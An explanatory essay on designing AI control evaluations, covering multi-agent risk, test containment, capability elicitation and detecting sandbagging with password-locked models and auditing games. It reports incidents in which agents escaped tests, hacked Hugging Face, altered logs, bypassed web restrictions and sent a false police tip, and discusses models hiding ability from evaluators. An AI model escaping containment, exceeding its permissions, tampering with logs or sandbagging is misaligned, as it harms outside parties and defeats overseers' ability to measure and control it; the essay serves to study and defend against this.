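Before the first run, the company should set the highest success rate it would accept from the agent. Suppose it hasn't, and the agent gets the records in 3 runs out of 100. Someone will suggest that 3 per cent is tolerable, and someone else will say that one of the three shouldn't count because the agent read only a customer's postcode. Both may be right, but it is hard to judge fairly when a launch depends on the answer. The written plan should therefore say what counts as a success, how many runs there will be, which faults make a run invalid, and what the company will do if the agent exceeds the limit. A company that would accept 3 per cent might set the limit at 2 per cent to leave a safety margin.

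Redwood Research restricts its argument to "stationary" deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Real deployments change, so Redwood suggests treating them as a series of fixed periods. For each period, evaluators test a version of the deployment that is at least as dangerous as the real one will be, and they test again when conditions change. The method depends on the company keeping the model on secure servers, so that it can notice and respond if someone invents a better way to get dangerous work out of the model. The company couldn't do this if the model had leaked.

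Retesting is needed after certain changes as well as on fixed dates. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. For the coding agent, the plan could list the changes that immediately void the result: a new model version, a new tool or permission, a change to the monitoring rules, or fewer engineers to review requests.

An agent can also change the deployment. While cleaning up after the July incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. Evaluators who restore every machine to a clean state before each run will never see an agent benefit from something it set up in an earlier run. If the real machines keep their state from one task to the next, the test machines should do the same in some of the runs.

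### Several agents at once

Suppose the company runs 200 copies of the coding agent, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the records. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Even if the copies influence one another, the probability cannot exceed 200 times 0.1 per cent, or 20 per cent. But this limit holds only if 0.1 per cent is each copy's chance when it works alongside the others. A figure from tests on a single copy could be far too low, because copies that communicate can learn from each other's failures.

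METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This was often because some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk but produced information for the rest. An agent working alone may be shut down after one failure, but a group can continue after many if nobody notices that the failures are connected.

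The bounding adversary for 200 agents is therefore a red team that controls all 200 and lets them communicate. OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents had no way to communicate, so a company that believes this about its own agents would need to test that belief before relying on it.

Assuming that all 200 agents are hostile is extreme. In July only about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI quotes others that refused on ethical grounds. But a few agents can influence many others. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it doubted it had permission, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Evaluators could add a second test, with one hostile copy among 199 ordinary ones, and count how many it recruits. This would measure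 propensity, but the bound would still come from the test in which every copy is hostile.

More agents also mean more work for the people who watch them. If each of the 200 copies sends forty approval requests in a morning, the engineers face 8,000. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, examines failures that include agents overloading human oversight, coordinating in hidden ways, and exchanging messages that people can no longer follow. A monitor that reads one agent's log at a time could easily miss a plan divided among twenty agents.

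Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation controls them all. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The framework draws on existing research and includes no new experiments, but it implies that the tier affects how much of a system a company can reproduce in a control evaluation. A company in the first tier can rebuild its whole system for a test. If its coding agent exchanges messages with a supplier's agent, the company needs either the supplier's help or a stand-in for that agent. On the open internet, the company cannot know which agents to include, so it would do better to limit what its own agent can reach and test those limits.

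### Containing the test

In a control evaluation, testers remove a capable agent's restraint and tell it to break through safeguards. The July agents had no such instruction. They were taking ExploitGym, a capability test in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full capability.

An early warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert was traced to the test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI found a more serious break-in on 5 July, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents got out again through previously unknown flaws in a service the test environment relied on.

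Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, obtained passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, other agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

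The scale became clear a month later. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with the one or two agents in earlier reports. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also say their data missed a small part of the activity. These limits make the counts approximate but don't put the basic finding in doubt.

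Impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some training of new models. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation. It requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

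Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In separate tests, the AI Security Institute gave models internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

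On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some involving US government websites. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

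In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut live web access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

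Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices the company now asks outside testers to follow. Two of them need adapting for a control evaluation. The first is to confirm that every task is solvable. If the containment works, however, the agent's task has no solution, and impossible tasks drove the July agents to look elsewhere. The second is to say in every prompt what is out of bounds, but a control evaluation tells the agent to cross a boundary. Evaluators can manage both problems by building an inner boundary for the agent to attack and an outer one that protects everybody else.

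The incidents suggest these precautions:

1. Build the outer boundary from parts that the inner one doesn't use, and block internet access by default. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.
2. Check the outer boundary before every evaluation. Anthropic recommends having the model itself try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
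3. Say exactly what the agent may attack, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone has misconfigured the network, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Invented companies should not share a name with real ones, as happened in one of Anthropic's cases.
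4. Confirm that the agent can complete the task with the inner safeguards switched off. Then limit the length of each run, and accept "I could not get the records" as a proper way to finish.
5. Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as they happen, and end the run automatically if it goes out of bounds. Keep the records of the run where the agent can't change them. METR found small alterations by agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use.
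6. Before the first run, name someone who can stop the test, and make stopping the default when an alarm is unexplained.

The third precaution makes it obvious to the agent that it is in a test. That would spoil a measurement of how the agent behaves by default, but it matters less in a control evaluation because the red team has already told the agent to attack.

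## Bringing out the model's full capability

Once the evaluators have settled the harm, the safeguards and the outer boundary, the red team must make the agent as good at the attack as possible. If it does this badly, the containment will look better than it is. In the earlier example, the coding agent fetched the fake records in 40 of 50 attempts on an open practice network. Suppose it had succeeded in only 6 of 50 when given a plain instruction. The red team can try to close a gap like that with better prompts, tools and scaffolding, repeated attempts, helpful-only training, and fine-tuning (further training) on the attack. Each usually costs more than the one before, although thousands of repeated attempts can cost more than a short training run.

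### From a better prompt to further training

Prompting changes only the words the model receives. Evaluators clarify ambiguous instructions, use the format the model expects, and ask it to plan or to break the task into parts. They can also raise the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it answers. These changes remove failures in which the agent misunderstood the task or wrote a command in the wrong format. But a prompt that suits one model can hold back another. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model that writes and reasons about code did best on written chemistry and biology questions with no standing instructions. Prompting also can't reveal an ability that the model needs tools to use, or one that it refuses to use.

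Tools such as a command line or a browser let a model act and look things up. Scaffolding helps it through long tasks by keeping track of progress, handing parts of the job to other copies, or having copies criticise one another's plans. Tools and scaffolding remove failures caused by missing information or losing track of the task, but they do little if the model ignores them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve hacking challenges with a browser available. The model ignored the browser 74 per cent of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time.

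Repeated attempts help when a model can do a task but does it unreliably. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (known as pass@$k$) is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 10 per cent chance per attempt becomes 65 per cent over ten attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with an exponent $\alpha$:

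$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

With $p$ at 10 per cent, reaching a 75 per cent chance takes 14 attempts if $\alpha$ is 1, but 174 if $\alpha$ is 0.5.

The coding agent can draft ten plans and carry out only the best, and the drafting raises no alarm unless the company monitors the agent's reasoning. If the agent makes ten attempts on the live network, it has ten chances of being caught, through the log or by the engineer. A control evaluation can therefore let the red team use as many drafts as it likes, but it has to count every live attempt. Drafting helps only if the agent can tell a good plan from a bad one.

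Helpful-only training removes refusals and milder reluctance, such as giving a vague answer when the task called for a command, but it doesn't add skill. It is convenient because one helpful-only model can be used in many different evaluations.

Fine-tuning on the capability of interest goes further by training the model on tasks that resemble the attack. It can bring out abilities that no prompt can, and it may correct bad habits such as giving up early. It can't make up for training tasks that are too few or too unlike the real one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. That is cheap for a developer, but a company that only rents access to a model may be unable to fine-tune it at all.

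### When is prompting a helpful-only model enough?

Redwood Research sets out what a developer would have to establish before stopping at a well-prompted helpful-only model:

1. The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. The model is unlikely to have any that remain.

Redwood lists three obstacles to bringing out a model's full capability and says there may be more. The first is an aversion to harm that persists even in a model trained to comply. The second is imitation of people. On a task where it could outdo any human, a model might produce what a person would have written instead of working out the best approach. The third is sandbagging.

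Whether training removes an aversion depends on how broad the aversion is. If the coding agent is reluctant to steal anything, a few theft tasks in the helpful-only training will expose the reluctance, and training can remove it. If the agent is reluctant to steal only payment details, and no training task involves them, the reluctance will remain during the test. Sandbagging could be even narrower, since a model might hold back only on the most important tests, so evaluators need to check for it separately.

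There is evidence that some reluctance survives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic had seen the same in the previous model. It believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, which is plausible when results are averaged over many tasks. That would be less reassuring in a control evaluation whose result depends entirely on one kind of theft.

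The argument also doesn't cover the red team's skill. Even a willing model will fail if the red team gives it a poor prompt and no command line, and the developer has to rule out this cause of failure separately.

### The argument for fine-tuning on the capability

If the developer can't show that the remaining underperformance is unlikely, it can try to train it away. It fine-tunes the model on one set of dangerous tasks and measures it on another. Redwood's argument for this method comes down to three claims:

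1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming earns the model a worse score in training.
3. Wherever underperforming earns a worse score, training removes it.

The obvious way to support claim 1 is to draw the training and test sets at random from the same pool. That works for thousands of tasks but not for ten. If the developer splits ten tasks evenly between training and testing, and the model is reluctant on only one, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it. Developers also have a reason to make the two sets differ, because a model trained on near-copies of the test may learn a skill it didn't have before. But the more the sets differ, the weaker claim 1 becomes.

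For claim 2, the difficulty is that someone has to recognise good work. A model trained to copy people's examples learns to do no better than those people, and possibly worse than it could do in its own way. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so copying humans might have slowed them down. The coding agent's case is easier because software can check whether the agent reached the records before anything stopped it. Evaluators could use this result as the score in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. But if the agent never succeeds, training has nothing to strengthen, so the red team has to begin with easier versions of the task.

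Claim 3 can fail if training needs more examples than the developer has. Redwood worries more about such mundane problems than about a model strategically interfering with its training, and it says that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question. It is acceptable for the model to still underperform slightly if the safety margin covers the gap.

Fine-tuning can also overstate a model's capability by teaching it a skill it lacked. Redwood thinks even GPT-2, a weak early model, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a certain date appeared in its prompt, but that wouldn't show whether it could have done so before the training. When the goal is an upper bound on capability, this error is safe but wasteful, because the company builds containment against a skill the model gained only from the fine-tuning.

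### The AI Security Institute's protocol

Teams that each improvise their own elicitation can't easily learn from one another or compare results. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute wrote for its own researchers. Its items on scientific rigour include a baseline for comparison, a chosen type of analysis, a pilot study, and precautions against test data leaking into the tuning. To share knowledge, researchers report results in a common format and include the methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. In the last part, on elicitation technique, researchers fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats much of this last part as still evolving.

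It also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. A control evaluation has no such attacker to represent, so its red team should normally use the strongest elicitation method its resources allow.

The institute reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Its figures match those of Davidson and colleagues, who reviewed published improvements to finished models and converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain". Let $P(C)$ be the score of an ordinary model trained with an amount of compute $C$, and $P_E(C)$ the score of the same model with an enhancement $E$. The gain is

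$$G = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } P(C') = P_E(C)$$

If a better scaffold lifts a model from 30 to 50 per cent, and a model without it would need eight times the training compute to reach 50, the gain is 8. Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and some above 20. On those figures, a red team that skips elicitation could in effect be testing a model trained with a fifth or a twentieth of the compute.

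These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers are more likely to publish an enhancement that worked. The review also dates from 2023, and developers now build much of this enhancement into the model before release by training it to reason and use tools. The figures are a reason to take elicitation seriously, but evaluators can't multiply a measured score by them.

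When a red team tries many methods and reports the best score, that score tends to overstate the method's true success rate. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30 per cent. The best-looking prompt will typically score about 42 per cent by luck alone. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and European members, recommends splitting the tasks three ways: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final measurement, which nobody looks at until tuning is over. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and what matters is that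 each set has enough tasks.

A score inflated by luck errs on the safe side when it is used as an upper bound. But the inflation would bias a comparison between two sets of safeguards if the red team had tried 20 prompts against one and only three against the other.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and alter them, including by training away its refusals, and the developer can't recall it. So before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI built the most dangerous version they could of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and evaluated that version.

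The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly 0 per cent while preserving the model's general abilities. The researchers also trained one version to be more skilled at biology, using a web browser, and another to be more skilled at cybersecurity, using a command line. The biology training also removed refusals.

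Results differed sharply between biology and cybersecurity. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training on data aimed at that weakness. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused on the researchers' tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Training on hacking challenges raised the score slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Many of the failures had little to do with hacking skill, such as using time poorly, mishandling tools and abandoning good approaches too soon.

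The researchers then compared the results with o3's, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" danger level in both fields. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 in cybersecurity.

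The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology. However, the researchers did not fine-tune the models they compared it with (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) or give them the same tools. The comparison therefore underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models, and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. When gpt-oss was tested without fine-tuning or browsing, at least one other open-weight model performed at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

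To use more computing at test time, the researchers had many copies of the model answer each question on a multiple-choice biology test and took the most common answer. This majority voting did not improve the score, however many copies they used. Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is the one the model gives most often. A large vote will almost always be right if the model picks the right option 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong options 20 per cent, but almost always wrong if it picks the right option 30 per cent of the time and one wrong option 50 per cent. Gains on the first kind of question and losses on the second could cancel out.

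In cybersecurity, neither training the model on another model's successful solutions nor having it choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points to its score. Retrying did raise the score, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

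The study may still have missed some capability. It lists as limitations its small training sets, its simple scaffolding, and the decision not to retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One recommendation was to report refusals before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could separate unwillingness from inability. METR had to limit itself to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. METR also describes a case outside the study's assumptions, in which a biology start-up retrains the model heavily and then releases its own version. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for the "High" level in biology in advance, but did not disclose them.

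The study resembles a control evaluation in that the researchers replaced the released model with a more dangerous stand-in, removed refusals and raised skill together, and compared the result with a reference point. But their stand-in represents a human attacker, so they could justify its strength by citing the attacker's budget and expertise, and the coding agent's red team can't do that.

The study also didn't include any containment, because a model on a stranger's computer has none around it. The comparison with rival models doesn't carry over either. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add little risk. But the company's customers are no safer just because another firm's agent could have stolen their records as easily.

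### What developers have done since

Developers' reports from 2026 show no settled standard for bringing out a model's full capability. Meta tested its Code World Model with a range of prompts and reported the best result for each area. It gave each hacking challenge ten attempts of 15 minutes, because it had found that successful runs usually finished well within that time. It did not fine-tune the model for harm, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for an open-weight release, because one expert can fine-tune the model and publish the result for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Meta says it plans to try malicious fine-tuning in future assessments.

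Meta also tested gpt-oss-120b for comparison and saw several possible "soft refusals", in which the model gave general advice about a hacking challenge without attempting it. Wallace and colleagues had found no refusals in their cybersecurity tests. The tests and tools differed, so both findings may be right, but counting only outright refusals can miss other signs of unwillingness.

In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) adjusts for refusals by identifying them with probes and counting them as successes. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 15 and fails 25. Its raw score is 60 per cent. Leaving out the refusals gives 60 of 85, or 71 per cent, and counting them as successes gives 75 per cent. Only the last figure is still an upper bound if the model could have solved every task it refused. The method is cautious and takes little work, but it doesn't correct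 for low-effort answers that the probes don't flag.

Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for biology and chemistry tests where refusals would have lowered the score, and the final model for others. It calls the snapshot representative, but a snapshot from partway through training may lack some of the final model's skill. Anthropic also says the model's flaws in judgement, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, may be worse in the helpful-only version. A red team can check for this kind of damage by running the helpful-only and ordinary versions on the same harmless tasks. If the helpful-only version scores lower, it isn't a safe stand-in for the ordinary one.

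The same system card includes results closer to what a control evaluation needs. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without being detected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6's limited ability on long software tasks, and its limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace, as part of its case that the model was unlikely to commit sabotage. If these abilities had been measured with weak elicitation, that part of the case would have been weak too. The report separately assesses a version of the model with reduced refusals.

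Outsiders often can't check any of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM. All three covered some items less well, including a detailed list of elicitation conditions.

### Signs that elicitation was too weak

The clearest sign that a test has understated a model's capability is that somebody else gets a much better result from the same model. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives two examples. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had already got 0.51. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own test, so the choice of evaluator made a far larger difference than the new model did. Outside researchers also repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation,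 and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.

A company that tests its own coding agent may have no outside result to compare with. It can still read the transcripts of failed runs. The International Network's guidance recommends looking for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, with automated scans where there are too many transcripts to read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, likewise asks developers to separate the limits of a model's ability from its safety refusals. Several patterns should send the red team back to work:

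| What the evaluators see | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| General advice where the task needed a command | Soft refusal | Helpful-only training |
| Correct plans, but commands that don't run | Wrong format or poor tools | Fix the prompt or the scaffolding |
| Many runs stop at the time limit | Too little time or reasoning effort | Raise both until the score levels off |
| The agent manages each step alone but not in sequence | It loses track of the task | Scaffolding that keeps notes |
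| Scores on public tests fall below the developer's own | A faulty or degraded copy of the model | Check the settings and the provider |

The last row is easy to overlook. Two providers can serve nominally the same model with different context lengths (how much text the model can take in at once) or numerical precision, which can noticeably change what the model can do.

Red teams should also look at how much each new method added. Suppose the coding agent's successes on the open practice network rose from 6 in 50 with a plain instruction to 14 with a better prompt, 25 with tools, 29 with selection among drafts, 36 with helpful-only training and 40 with fine-tuning. The gains seem to be shrinking, but with only 50 attempts at each stage, the last gain, of 8 percentage points, has a standard error of about 8.5 points. The true gain from fine-tuning could be nothing or more than 20 points,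 and in the second case further training might add much more. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 900 attempts with each version. Even then, the success rate might have stopped rising only because the red team had run out of ideas.

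## Checking whether the model is holding back

The success rate might also stop rising because the agent is sandbagging. Suppose it reaches the fake records in 3 of 100 runs against the full containment, but could reach them in 30 if it did its best. The company would take 3 per cent as an upper bound and deploy an agent that could succeed 30 per cent of the time. The bound relied on the inequality $s_{\text{model}} \le s_{\text{red}}$, and the red team built its stand-in from the same model. If the stand-in holds back in testing and the deployed model doesn't, $s_{\text{red}}$ is 3 per cent, $s_{\text{model}}$ is 30 per cent, and the inequality is false. More runs would only make the 3 per cent estimate more precise.

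Sandbagging is an easy strategy to think of. Redwood Research compares the model to a prisoner whose warden asks for an escape attempt to see how clever the prisoner is. But if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores there stand out against its other scores and those of earlier models. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training to make it more useful will probably remove the behavior.

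The dilemma is weaker when evaluators don't know what score to expect. They have a fair idea how many programming problems a new model should solve, but much less idea how often it should be able to get past a particular log monitor and a particular engineer. A control evaluation depends heavily on that second skill.

### Password-locked models

With an ordinary model, evaluators can't tell whether elicitation found everything, because they have nothing to compare the result with. They can if they first build a model organism (a model deliberately given an unwanted trait for study) whose hidden capability they already know. A password-locked model does a task well when a password appears in its prompt, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. If $x$ is a task and each $\pi$ is a model's pattern of answers, then

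$$\pi_{\text{locked}}(x) \approx \pi_{\text{weak}}(x), \qquad \pi_{\text{locked}}(\text{password} + x) \approx \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)$$

Evaluators apply their elicitation method to a password-locked model without the password, then use the password to see how much the method missed. A Redwood post, *Password-locked models*, also suggests studying them to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

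Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score a method by the share of the gap it closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

If a locked coding agent gets the records in 10 per cent of attempts without the password and 80 per cent with it, a method that raises the rate to 73 per cent has an $R$ of 0.9.

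In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tried several methods of recovering hidden skills from locked models with about 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on correct worked answers did best. When the task called for a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from.

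Locked models trained on poor demonstrations didn't reach their full performance, however many demonstrations the researchers used. When trained on a weaker model's answers, they did better than that model but worse than they could with the password. A red team that fine-tunes a new agent on an older agent's transcripts could likewise fail to bring out the new agent's full capability.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden skill in writing and criticising code. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, so training had almost no correct attempts to reinforce.

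Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

More recent results are less encouraging. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models on a few correct demonstrations and got average accuracies of only 28 and 18 per cent. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 58 and 51 per cent. Fine-tuning did better on a model with a tougher kind of lock, giving 58 per cent compared with 27 per cent from the five examples.

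The benchmarks in that study were multiple choice, which may explain part of the difference from the 2024 results. But fine-tuning was also erratic. In one test, on a model the researchers had merely instructed to underperform, it averaged 77 per cent with a spread of 32 points over five runs. A red team that fine-tunes once and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about whether the model is holding back.

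### The auditing game

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging for themselves. A red team of three or four researchers prepared five models and a set of tests, and a blue team of about the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. Most of the researchers came from the AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI.

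Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which hid some of their ability unless given a password. To ensure a real gap to detect, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. The other three were benign, and each had to score no more than 5 percentage points below the model it came from. The red team could give any model odd habits to attract suspicion. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to each sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to each benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence. It could not compare the five models with one another, but it had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that it knew to be honest.

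The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The blue team gave these overall probabilities of sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
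| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the trusted model | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to look for deception, but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

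Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest weak model because it had learned to imitate one, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Changing the prompt didn't help either. The team tried prompts ranging from worked examples to Bible verses, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did. The probes reacted strongly to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

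Expectations strongly influenced the verdict on Yew. Yew was the trusted model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better, so it read ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging.

In phase two the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned a model on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving one problem from a test, then checked how far the model's score on that test rose. Cedar's scores jumped, roughly in line with how much it had been holding back, and the team reversed its verdict on Cedar. It also stopped suspecting Maple. It now had two models right instead of three, because it had also cleared Oak.

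The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, and training Oak on other tests had not improved its hacking. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one correct hacking demonstration, and its hacking score rose by about 35 points. So a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models, although the blue team saw this in only one of them.

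Oak also shows that the effects of fine-tuning on one subject don't always spread to others. They spread in the 2024 experiments when the researchers had locked all the subjects, and in Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not in Oak, which held back on one kind of task.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. Refusals dropped almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success, often with training data much closer to the tests. Still, a red team shouldn't assume that a helpful-only model is giving its full effort.

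The game had only one blue team and a few models, so its results can't be used to estimate any method's error rate, but they show that careful people with good tools can do worse than guessing.

### Removing underperformance and detecting it

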